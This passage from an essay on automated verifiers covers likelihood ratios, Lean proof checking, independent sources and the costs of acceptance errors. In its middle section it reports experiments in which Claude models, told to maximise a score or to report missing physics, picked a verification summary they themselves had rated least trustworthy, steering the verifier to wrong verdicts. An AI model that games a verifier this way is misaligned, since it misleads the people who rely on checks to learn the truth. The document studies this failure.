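In one example, the library contains the right equation. With 25 points in time and two test functions, the verifier finds it, and the summary scores 10.87. With 7 points and five test functions, the misfit is 0.953 and the verifier wrongly rejects the library. The rejection adds a bonus of 3.77, for a total of 13.77. Seven points are too few to follow the faster waves, so the sums are wrong, and the verifier treats the numerical error as missing physics.

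Oikonomou and Raonic compared three ways to choose the summary, first on their own simulations and then on PDEBench, a published collection of simulated physics problems.

| Choice of summary | Own simulations: right / wrong / undecided | PDEBench: right / wrong / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 300 / 1,500 / 0 | 828 / 72 / 0 |
| Four summaries must agree | 1,435 / 3 / 362 | 645 / 0 / 255 |
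| Always 25 points and five test functions | 1,442 / 41 / 317 | 900 / 0 / 0 |

In the simulations, the library contained the right equation in 1,500 runs and lacked a necessary term in the other 300. Choosing by score produced "outside library" in all 1,800 runs. The likelihood ratio of that verdict is therefore exactly 1, so it gives no information about whether the library was complete. With seven time points, the size of the misfit separated real omissions from false ones only slightly better than guessing, with a score of 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A finer summary separated them perfectly, but the test included only one kind of omission.

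On PDEBench, most errors went the other way. In 69 of the 72 wrong verdicts, the verifier accepted an equation without diffusion. The wrong equations had a median misfit of 0.0033, while the right ones had 0.0086 under the finest summary, so choosing by fit would have favored the wrong equation.

The score is part of the cause, since adjusting two of its constants afterwards cut the false rejections in one set of cases from 180 out of 180 to 13. But the wording of a request can have the same effect as a bad score. Oikonomou and Raonic asked three Claude models to choose a summary in 180 cases where the library was complete. Each model caused between 2 and 7 wrong verdicts when told to be accurate, between 102 and 174 when told to maximise the score, and at least 179 when told to report missing physics. In 188 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 named the summary with seven points and five test functions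 as the least trustworthy, yet it chose that summary in 175 of them when a separate prompt asked it to report missing physics.

So the generator doesn't have to write the evidence to control the verdict. Choosing among accurate calculations from the same data is enough.

Requiring four summaries to agree nearly eliminated the errors, but all four come from the same data. The main simulations had at most 0.5% noise. With 10% noise, the agreement rule gave wrong verdicts in 169 of 240 runs. In a harder, two-dimensional test with 15,000 runs, the summaries agreed on a wrong answer 6,761 times. Oikonomou and Raonic reasonably don't treat that as an estimate of how often agreement fails, because the verifier was unfit for the test and was right only 57% of the time even on detailed data without noise. The test still shows that all four summaries can agree on a wrong answer.

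They also prove a version of the identical-evidence argument for their agreement rules. If the hidden truth changes but the evidence stays the same, the rules must give the same answer.

### Objections

If Lean's logic and kernel are sound, a checked proof establishes that the formal statement is true, not just that it is consistent with the evidence. A false statement has no proof, so the chance of accepting one is zero and the likelihood ratio has no upper limit. Checking can also establish truth outside mathematics when the verifier reproduces exactly what was claimed, such as when a maintainer runs a program on the reported input and it crashes.

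However, the objection holds only for the formal statement. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not "whether it is the intended statement". When a translation omits half of a competition problem, as in Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit, the proof is as valid as it would be for a faithful translation.

People rely on sources too. Hardly anyone has measured the Philippine economy, and a reader who trusts the World Bank's figure is in much the same position as Solatorio's program. So checking a claim against a source is still useful, and the problem isn't unique to machines. But this doesn't refute the argument, because the same evidence would mislead a person too.

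A source is good when its contents depend on the facts. If the economy had grown faster, the statistics office would probably have published a higher number. A model that makes up a growth rate would have written the same sentence either way. People also have an advantage over most of these verifiers because they aren't limited to a fixed set of sources. An economist who finds 6.59% surprisingly high can look for another figure.

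Checking a figure against a second, independent source narrows the gap between consistency and truth. If two sources make errors independently and each has a likelihood ratio of 10, their agreement has a ratio of 100, but the ratio stays at 10 if one source copied its figure from the other.

Lean's developers apply this idea to kernels. Comparator has a "paranoid" setting that checks a proof with several independently written kernels. The remaining risks listed in the manual include a bug that affects every kernel at once and a mistake in the challenge file. Adding kernels makes a shared bug less likely, but it doesn't help with a mistake in the challenge file because every kernel checks the same statement.

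Independence can also reduce the number of correct verdicts. In a separate test of 720 runs, Oikonomou and Raonic compared two sets of test functions that overlapped with two that had none in common. Neither arrangement produced a wrong verdict, but removing the overlap cut the number of correct ones from 605 to 489. Independent sources are probably the best remedy available outside mathematics, but how much they help depends on whether their errors have different causes, which is often hard to find out.

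### True claims that a verifier refuses

Stricter evidence requirements also exclude true claims. In the 180 PDEBench runs where the library lacked a diffusion term, always using the finest summary gave the right answer every time, while the agreement rule never produced a verdict.

Some true claims have no acceptable evidence, even in mathematics. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers without a proof. In other cases, nobody kept a receipt, the log didn't record the action, or the flaw lets an attacker delete something without revealing a secret. The verifier then refuses the claim because evidence is missing, so "not accepted" doesn't mean "false". Giving gaps a separate status, as He and Liu do, helps prevent that misreading. Sauron's rule of marking undecided requirements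 as unmet makes it more likely, even if the rule suits training.

Accepting only checkable claims probably also does harm more slowly, by giving people and agents a reason to make claims that are easy to check instead of claims that matter more. The gate that measures readability by sentence length already gives writers such a reason.

How strict a verifier should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *F* the cost of accepting a false claim and *R* the cost of refusing a true one. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and refusing has an expected cost of *pR*. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

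*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *R*

In the Sauron example, the odds that an acceptance was correct were about 76 to 1, so relying on it makes sense unless a false acceptance does more than 76 times as much harm as a false refusal. That might be true of a proof that other mathematicians will build on for decades, but it almost certainly isn't true of a travel refund.

The rule can also favour acting on a claim with no checkable evidence. Suppose a patient says she is allergic to a drug and no record confirms it. If ignoring a true warning does 100 times as much harm as heeding a false one, the doctor should avoid the drug whenever the chance that she is right exceeds about 1%. The doctor should record that she reported an allergy and that nobody has confirmed it.
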